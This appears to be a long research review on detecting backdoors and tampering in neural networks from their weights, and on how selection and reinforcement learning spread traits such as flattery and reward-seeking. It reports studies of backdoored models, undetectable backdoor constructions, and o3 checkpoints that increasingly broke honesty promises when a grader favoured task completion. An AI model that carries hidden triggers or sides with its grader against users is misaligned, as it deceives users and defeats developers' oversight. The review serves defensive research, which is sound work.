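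Researchers have also tried to estimate how likely trained transformers are to produce rare outputs. *Low probability estimation*, a FAR.AI page about work by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that analysed the models' internals beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. It doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

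The networks in *AlgZoo* are much smaller, with 8 to 1,408 weights each. ARC has worked most on a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each network reads the numbers one at a time and updates a small set of hidden neurons.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far cheaper than sampling |
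| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller. The 10-weight network chooses between them by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which region of the plane the inputs fall in. In four of the six regions, the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. The error rate calculated from this geometry is about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Reaching that precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

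This analysis checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. For the 432-weight network, it found clear roles for five of the 16 hidden neurons, including the two near-copies described above. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and small errors in the approximations accumulate. ARC also built a network by hand that uses similar quantities and reaches 99% accuracy, but this doesn't explain the trained network's accuracy.

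An estimate for one network could be accurate by luck, so ARC suggests testing a method on many versions of the network. Adding random noise to the network's weights produces these versions with little compute. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds takes more compute but is a better test, and ARC has released five more networks of the same design for this purpose.

ARC has kept trained networks out of its public competition, partly because contestants could exploit a known training set-up. They could train many networks and fit a formula that predicts the average output from the weights, much like the accuracy predictors in the previous section. Such a formula would be hard for a mechanistic method to beat on typical networks. But because it was fitted to typical networks, it might well fail on the rare abnormal network that a defender worries about.

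### Objections and replies

ARC recommends a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. His greatest concern is that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. Any explanation of the model has to include such facts as assumptions. But if "this model behaves well when asked to" could also be an assumption, the explanation would be useless for detecting deception, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which assumptions to allow.

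A related objection is that a search for good explanations could spend its computation on explanations the model doesn't use. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity causes both. The search could then rediscover Newton's theory and run out of computation before it explained anything relevant to deception.

These posts describe ARC's plans before the matching sampling principle became central to them. ARC's newer approach is to explain everything the network computes and to accept only facts about the outside world as given. An ARC researcher justifies treating the two differently on the grounds that gradient descent has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the natural world in this way, though deliberately poisoned training data would be an exception. On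 this view, "this model always behaves well" could not be accepted as a basic fact about the data, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

ARC now hopes to find a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure produced by training. It no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. The estimator would calculate unstructured details as needed, and more computation would make its answers more precise. ARC acknowledges that this makes the programme more ambitious.

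Real data remains a difficulty even if the reply is right. Cumulant propagation starts from an exact description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the requests that people send to a language model. In simple cases, samples can supply what is missing from the description. For instance, if the inputs are Gaussian with an unknown mean, an algorithm can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the average output from the weights. The ARC researcher says the group has spent very little time on harder cases.

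The estimator also needs a precisely defined quantity to estimate. Critics object that whether an action is harmful often depends on people's intentions and circumstances, so analyzing the weights cannot settle it. ARC's plan assumes that someone can supply a function that scores outputs as good or bad, and the same researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In reply to a comment, ARC said that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone.

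## Clean reference populations in tests for tampering

A defender with a sample from the clean reference population can test whether a network's weights look normal without being able to explain how the network works. The defender computes a score from the suspect network's weights, computes the same score for each clean network in the sample, and raises an alarm if the suspect's score is unusually high.

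### What a false-alarm rate depends on

Suppose the defender has n clean networks and raises an alarm when the suspect scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 networks is equally likely to have the highest score, so the false-alarm rate is

1/(n + 1)

If a clean suspect network comes from the same distribution as n clean reference networks, the chance that it scores above all of them is 1/(n + 1). This is 17% with five reference networks and 1% with 99. The formula no longer applies if the suspect comes from a different distribution. For example, clean networks trained at an unusual learning rate might always score above all 99.

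Random matrix theory cannot replace a sample of clean models, because trained weight matrices have outlying singular values even without tampering.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUC applies only to the tampered and clean populations used to measure it.

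### TrojAI

The largest collection of clean and tampered networks comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. (A trojan is another name for a backdoor.) *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. They range from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. In each round, teams received labelled examples for one kind of task and submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on networks the teams had never seen.

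The organisers tried to make the clean and tampered networks equally good at their ordinary task. A badly trained clean network makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor, so they released only networks that met an accuracy standard. They left out more than 28,000 others, which either missed the standard or were surplus. The clean population is therefore a filtered sample of the trained distribution, and false-alarm rates measured on it may not apply to an ordinary network that would have failed the filter.

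False alarms were still a problem. Networks in these collections count as clean if nobody planted a backdoor in them, but some clean networks had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans".

The organisers trained networks from scratch where practical, because different seeds gave more varied weights. For larger networks they fine-tuned public models, which made tampering much easier to find from the weights, since a defender could subtract the original model's weights and examine only the change.

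### Outliers in the final layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, proposed a test that compares parts of the suspect network with one another. The final layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a backdoor sends every image with the trigger to one target class, training strengthens that row's response to features from all the classes, while each other row mostly learns the features of its own class. Features that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so the target row should end up with an unusually large average weight. The test measures how far the largest row average stands apart:

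Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If the averages run from −0.03 to 0.05 and the second largest is 0.01, Q is 0.5.

Standard statistical tables give a threshold for Q, so in principle the test can be run without clean networks, but measuring its real error rates requires them. Fields and colleagues used 502 clean and 174 tampered image classifiers from TrojAI, with several architectures and training sets. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, the test with a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the tampered networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. If one network in a thousand had such a backdoor, only about one in 40 flagged networks would have one.

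Triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but its table of thresholds lists a miss rate of 16.3% at the same false-alarm rate.

A more closely matched experiment used 60 classifiers of German traffic signs, all with the same architecture. The 40 tampered ones differed in target class, trigger size and position, and share of poisoned data. Q separated them perfectly from the 20 clean ones. But with only 20 clean networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

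The test failed on a tampered network that estimates people's ages. The target row's average was higher than in a clean counterpart, but the clean average was so low that the increase didn't make the row stand out from the others. A clean counterpart can therefore reveal a change that a comparison within one network misses, although a single counterpart can't show how much the average normally varies between runs.

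### Linear classifiers on weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tampered networks have larger weights, as might be expected of networks that react strongly to a small trigger. In a TrojAI round of image classifiers, the average norms of the weight matrices overlapped so much between clean and tampered networks that a threshold on them was right only half the time.

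The norms did contain some information, since a more flexible classifier that took each matrix's norm as a separate input labelled 64% of unseen networks correctly. Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for why these features worked, so it is hard to predict whether they would work on another population.

The main detector is a logistic regression on individual weights. It subtracts the weights of the public model from which the networks were fine-tuned, rescales each matrix, and keeps the 1,000 weights that best distinguish clean from tampered networks in the labelled examples. The table gives its AUC on hidden test networks.

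| TrojAI round | Task | Linear classifier | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the labelled and test networks came from different distributions and had different triggers, and the linear classifier did no better than chance. The only method that scored above 0.8 ran the networks and tried to reconstruct their triggers.

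The detector generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture. It also works less well on networks trained from scratch, because their neuron order is arbitrary. On two of four tasks in a competition that used such networks, its AUC was 0.54 and 0.44. Sorting the entries of each matrix by value removes the effect of neuron order, and raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. For fine-tuned networks, whose neurons are already lined up, sorting discards useful information, and it lowered the AUC for one image architecture from 1.0 to 0.80.

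### New triggers, tasks and settings

A detector can still work when only the trigger is new. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify images of clothing, fitted their detector on networks with one kind of trigger, and tested it on networks with another. All the clean networks came from the same set-up, and with sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. This suggests that the change in the clean networks contributed to the failure in round 13, though too much else differed between the two experiments to be sure.

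Reese and colleagues describe a broader test, in which the organisers ran the detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the networks from the other two. Most detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's later entries transferred better. Detectors were often robust to changes in architecture or source dataset, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the accuracy of the networks. A reference population therefore has to match the suspect network's training settings as well as its design.

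Weight-based detection also got worse as networks grew. A large network has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. It also has more weights, so a detector trained on few labelled examples is likely to overfit. Reese and colleagues warn that comparisons across sizes mix these effects with differences in architecture.

### Language models

TrojAI's language-model rounds were small. One had a test set of 12 models, and the best detector from each of four teams separated the clean models from the tampered ones perfectly. At least one of these detectors ran the model instead of relying on its weights alone. When the organisers tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

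Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows how much a clean population can contribute. The method takes the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights and measures how strongly it acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tunes:

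z = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

In two language models with roughly 360 million weights, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoors whose makers had not tried to evade the test. In three cases tested with and without the clean comparison, the method found all three triggers with it and none without it.

Here too, the clean population had to match the suspect model. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored about 5% above the alarm threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the normal size removed both false alarms. For a third model, the threshold was based on a single clean fine-tune, so by the formula above, another clean fine-tune would exceed it half the time.

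The largest model in these tests had half a billion weights, and the task was artificial. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights. The model reading the summaries flagged 40 of 47 updates with a backdoor that redirected users to a different web host, and 7 of 320 clean updates. When its instructions described the redirection as intended, it flagged one of the 47. Whether a change counts as tampering depends on what the developer wanted, which is not recorded in the weights.

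### Substitutes for a missing population

Developers usually train a frontier model once, with a combination of data and settings that nobody else has used. A defender therefore has no population of clean models trained the same way, and would have to use something else as a reference.

Earlier checkpoints of the same run share its architecture, data and seed, and could help expose tampering that happened after one of them was saved. But clean weights also change during training, and only other runs could show how much change is normal. If poisoned data was present from the start, there may be no clean checkpoint.

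Clean fine-tunes of the same base model can help detect tampering in a suspect fine-tune, but not in the base model. If the base has weights θ₀, the suspect θ₀ + Δ and the reference θ₀ + Δ′, subtracting the reference from the suspect leaves Δ − Δ′, so anything hidden in θ₀ cancels.

A developer could also train many small versions of the model with the same data and recipe, and plant backdoors in some of them. This would give a labelled population, but its weights would come from a different distribution than the large model's. Since detectors are sensitive to model size and training settings, a threshold set on the small models might not work for the large one.

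Testers can also make copies for comparison from the suspect network itself. Reese and colleagues report that one of the most successful methods with little reference data was to train several "student" networks to imitate the suspect, then compare the sizes of their weights with the suspect's. Discrepancies appeared when the suspect had a backdoor. This method resembles the distillation defence in the backdoor game. Making several such copies of a frontier model would be expensive.

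Sibling models, such as a developer's previous releases, can be closer in size to the suspect model. But they usually differ from it in data, architecture and settings, and any of these differences could explain an unusual statistic. They may also share a poisoned dataset or compromised training code with the suspect model, which would make the effects of tampering look normal.

### When the clean distribution is known exactly

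Even a perfect reference population would not always reveal tampering. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a certain class of deep feedforward networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor while keeping the distribution of the weights statistically close to that of honest training.

The closeness is in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is ε, every test that examines one network's weights satisfies

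detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + ε

With ε = 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no test can catch more than 2% of the tampered networks, however much computing power it uses. The older constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* give a weaker guarantee that covers only tests that run in a realistic amount of time. That paper also defines undetectability relative to a particular honest training algorithm, so its definition includes a clean reference.

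The theorem does not cover the transformers used in current language models. Where it applies, a defender facing a malicious trainer needs evidence from outside the weights, such as trustworthy records of the training.

Because the two distributions in the theorem are so close, nearly all honestly trained networks in this class must have the same weakness as the tampered ones, but nobody holds the secret needed to exploit it. The theorem does not give the probability that honest training will produce a network that behaves harmfully on a trigger.

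## How later training and model selection change the distribution

The average-case argument applies only if the deployed network is a representative draw from the distribution the defender studied, and a released language model may not be. Developers compare candidates, fine-tune the one they prefer, train it further with reinforcement learning, and drop models that fail their tests. Each of these steps can change the probability that the defender's method gets the released network wrong.

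### Choosing one of several runs

Suppose that a single run produces a bad network with probability d, and that a developer trains k networks and releases one. The released network can be bad only if at least one of the k was bad. Whatever rule the developer uses to choose,

P(released network is bad) ≤ kd

If d is 1 in 1,000 and k is 100, the limit is 10%. If the runs are independent, the exact limit is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ, or 9.5%. The simpler limit, kd, also covers dependent candidates, such as 100 checkpoints of one run, as long as each has at most probability d of being bad.

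The risk gets near this limit only if the rule picks a bad network whenever there is one. If the rule is unrelated to whether a network is bad, the risk stays at 0.1%. Selecting for ordinary accuracy may often add little risk, since the best-scoring seeds in Jordan's image classifiers were mostly lucky. But if scores follow a bell curve and bad networks score one standard deviation higher on average, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in the scoring, releasing the highest-scoring of 100 networks raises the risk from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

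A defender who doesn't know the rule for selecting a model has to plan for the worst possible rule. To keep the risk below 0.1% after a choice among 100 runs, the failure rate per run, d, must be below one in 100,000. Showing this by experiment would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

### When passing a test is bad news

A developer who shelves every model that fails an alignment test is also selecting. If bad networks pass the test with probability b and good ones with probability g, the share of bad networks among those that pass is

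db / (db + (1 − d)g)

Selecting networks with a test lowers the share of bad ones only if bad networks fail the test more often than good ones do. Suppose that 1% of networks are bad. If bad networks always pass and good ones pass half the time, about 2% of the networks that pass are bad, which is double the original share. If bad networks always pass and only one good network in ten does, the share rises to 9%. If bad networks pass 5% of the time and good ones half the time, it falls to 0.1%.

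Testing should help screen out most faults, but reward-seeking may be an exception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one whose behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its outputs. Such a model could score very well on an alignment test because it recognises the test. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between what the grader and the user preferred was a test, and submitted the code that the user would want. Retraining until a model passes could therefore raise the proportion of reward-seekers above that in the original distribution.

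Selection can also happen repeatedly. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of a model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the rest. Customers do something similar when they give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. If instances with a trait earn a reward 60% of the time and those without it 50%, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.2. After 20 rounds, a trait that began in 1% of instances would be in 28% of them, assuming that surviving instances keep their traits and the loop copies them to replace the dropped ones.

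### Fine-tuned copies of one network

Fine-tuning adds a change Δ to pretrained weights θ₀, so networks fine-tuned from the same θ₀ have weights θ₀ + Δ₁, θ₀ + Δ₂ and so on. They all start with their neurons in the same order, and developers usually fine-tune briefly and at a low learning rate, which keeps Δ small. Their weights can therefore vary much less than those of networks pretrained from different seeds.

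Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, fine-tuned large pretrained models to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions of people watching films. The main set-up used LoRA adapters with 8.9 million weights on a network with about 20 billion. For each region, they calculated how much the prediction depended on the film's pictures, sound and text. Maps of these contributions correlated at 0.996 to 1.000 between two seeds, and the most important input was the same for 97.2% of regions. Much of this similarity must come from the pretrained network, because even without adapters its maps correlated at 0.963 to 0.990 with the adapted ones.

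Ying and colleagues also averaged the predictions of 261 adapted models. If the models' errors have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ, the error variance of the average of n models is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the correlation ρ between models' errors is 0.9, averaging even an unlimited number of models would leave 90% of the variance. In experiments, changing the seed, the adapter's size or the subset of training data did little to make errors more independent, while changing the pretrained network or the part that reads out its activations did much more. By the same formula, a defender who compares fine-tuned copies will miss most errors that come from their shared starting point.

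Similar predictions don't require similar changes to the weights. LoRA adds a product BA to a pretrained matrix, usually with A random at the start and B zero. The first training step therefore changes only B. If the gradient for the whole matrix is uvᵀ, with u and v of length 1, that step changes the matrix by

−η u (AᵀAv)ᵀ

Suppose A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. For two seeds, the vectors AᵀAv are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.02, so the two weight changes are almost perpendicular too. Yet on the input v, both move the output in the same direction, −u, by similar amounts. On an unrelated input of the same length, each typically moves the output a quarter as much, in a direction that depends on the seed. This example covers only the first step for a simplified gradient, but it shows how two copies can agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere.

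Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can still disagree on important inputs. The BERT classifiers described earlier all began from the same pretrained weights, yet some relied on word overlap much more than others.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also share traits because one learned from another's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one form of this "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model is prompted to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes picks up the trait, even though the data never mentions cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

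The trait passed between models that shared a starting point, and a short calculation suggests why that matters. Let the student start at θ₀ and the teacher have weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, with half the squared error as its loss. If J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One step of gradient descent moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap between this step and δ is

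δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This is never negative, so to first order the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student that started from different weights would have different derivatives, so the guarantee wouldn't hold. The calculation doesn't prove that any particular trait will pass to the student, because the student may pick up other parts of δ. It also treats the trait as a change in weights, but in the cat experiment the teacher got its trait from a prompt.

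The LoRA paper attributes the effect to the fine-tuning method, which would make the effect less general than it first seemed. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the effect is limited to LoRA, full fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs may be safer in this respect.

When traits do pass from teacher to student, students of the same teacher are not independent draws. Testing ten of them for an inherited trait provides a lot of evidence about that teacher but little about how often other teachers would have passed on the same trait. The earlier bounds on failure rates assumed independent runs, so a defender can't count these ten students as ten runs.

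### Reinforcement learning from one starting point

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The seed also determines which answers the model generates. Two runs with the same starting weights and the same prompts in the same order can therefore learn from different data.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a Qwen model with 2 billion weights using 60 seeds. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In half the runs, the model was told that it could use the reward to shape itself, and in the other half it was just asked for a grade. The prompts were mostly about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. Afterwards, one of the trained models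 called itself the Guardian Angel of China, some produced strings of hyphenated words, and many claimed to have feelings or be conscious. Many of the models that made these claims said yes to almost any question, so some of the claims mean little.

This is direct evidence about a distribution over runs, and the spread was very wide. Zhong calls it a toy project, and self-chosen rewards probably exaggerate the spread. A run that happened to reward an odd style would produce more of it and so have more chances to reward it. A fixed external grader would often stop this feedback loop.

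### An equation for traits

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how RL can spread a trait that the grader never rewards. Let s(x, a) measure how strongly answer a to prompt x shows the trait. If Prₜ(x, a) is the probability of that pair at step t, the trait's average level is

Tₜ = Σ Prₜ(x, a) s(x, a)

A training step multiplies each pair's probability by some factor ω(x, a) = Prₜ₊₁(x, a) / Prₜ(x, a). The resulting change in the trait is

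Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where Δs is any change in the score of the same pair, and both terms are averages over the pairs at step t. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. It assumes that training never gives a positive probability to an answer that previously had none. If the score depends only on the text, as it does for flattery, Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. If the score comes from the model's internal activations, Δs can matter, because training may change how the model represents the trait.

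Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises by 4 percentage points, to 24%. The increase is the same whether the grader rewarded flattery or something that tends to accompany it.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and the trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

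They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. They varied how often the suggestions were right, trained models with three seeds for each setting, and tested the models on prompts with wrong suggestions.

| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that followed almost every wrong suggestion |
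|---|---|
| None given | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

When suggestions were usually right, copying them was an easy way to earn rewards, but some runs learned to do the arithmetic without depending on them. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how often each outcome occurs. If one run in three shows an outcome, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 1% to 91%.

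The estimated covariances, added up over training, came within 0.016 of the measured change in every setting. In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-weight model as it learned to solve word problems. They trained only layers after the one they measured, which made Δs zero. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Close agreement is expected, because the equation is an identity that holds for any update. The experiments therefore show that sampling can estimate the terms accurately, but not that anyone can predict a run in advance, since calculating ω requires the model from after the step. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism.

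### Why small early differences can grow

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance becomes

p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

Here p is the trait's current frequency, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without it. In the flattery example, the frequency rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04 in one step. With the same factors, a trait found in one answer in 1,000 would gain only 0.00025. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that a model's state before RL matters.

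Chance also matters when a trait is rare. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic runs, each update used 128 answers, so a trait found in one answer in 1,000 would appear in about 12% of updates. One run might reinforce the trait early, while another might first find a different way to earn the reward. This could explain why runs with different seeds split, though the experiment didn't test it.

Other aspects of RL may be more regular. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) found that the dominant part of the weight change grows linearly during a run, across 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating from early checkpoints kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times as fast. This makes a run easier to predict once it has begun, but it doesn't show how another seed would differ, and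 a rare behaviour could easily come from the part of the weight change that extrapolation leaves out.

### Reward-seeking over one long run

Højmark and colleagues studied a much larger model, OpenAI's o3, at several points in an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The difficulty is that a reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader prefers some behaviour f and the developers or users prefer the alternative. The other set reverses the preferences. If R is how often a copy shows f, the measure is

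Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents must describe parties with opposing preferences. In early experiments, they described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. The improved method was validated on three copies of an open-weight model, each trained to please a different party. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified each copy's party every time.

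One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader prefers completion | Grader prefers honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure changed comparatively little for other pairs of parties, such as users and developers, so the fine-tuning documents probably didn't cause the trend by themselves.

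These figures come from one run, and each percentage in the table is based on about 300 answers. They don't show what a run with a second RL seed would have produced, or whether the increase came from RL in general or from something specific to OpenAI's tasks and graders.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two results don't contradict each other, because Olmo's size, data and amount of RL differ from o3's, but they make it hard to treat reward-seeking as a typical result of RL.

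### Which strategies spread

One explanation for the o3 result is that working out what a grader wants helps on many tasks, while most skills help on only a few. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

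As a simpler example, suppose each of 1,000 updates multiplies the odds of any strategy it rewards by e^0.01, or about 1.01. If the updates are split evenly among ten types of task, a skill specific to one type is rewarded 100 times, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7. A strategy that works on every type is rewarded all 1,000 times, and its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000. With 100 types, the specific skill's odds would grow by only about 10%.

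The example assumes that what a model learns on one type of task transfers fully to the others. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* identifies the same condition, that reward-seeking has to transfer more easily than specific skills can be learned. Another comment points out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably transfers well too. Varied training could therefore favour useful general abilities as much as harmful strategies.

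*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework intended to measure the training pressures that make each trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively. The researchers report that experiments on several RL set-ups support the framework. Measuring the pressures in one run could help explain why a trait spread in that run, but how often it would spread across runs also depends on chance events early in training.

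If developers can measure an unwanted trait, they can try to select against it. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ · s(x, a)

This should work best for traits that are visible in the answers and unrelated to the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeker against a bad behaviour may only change its beliefs about what earns a reward in that setting. The model could then stop flattering users only where it expects a penalty.
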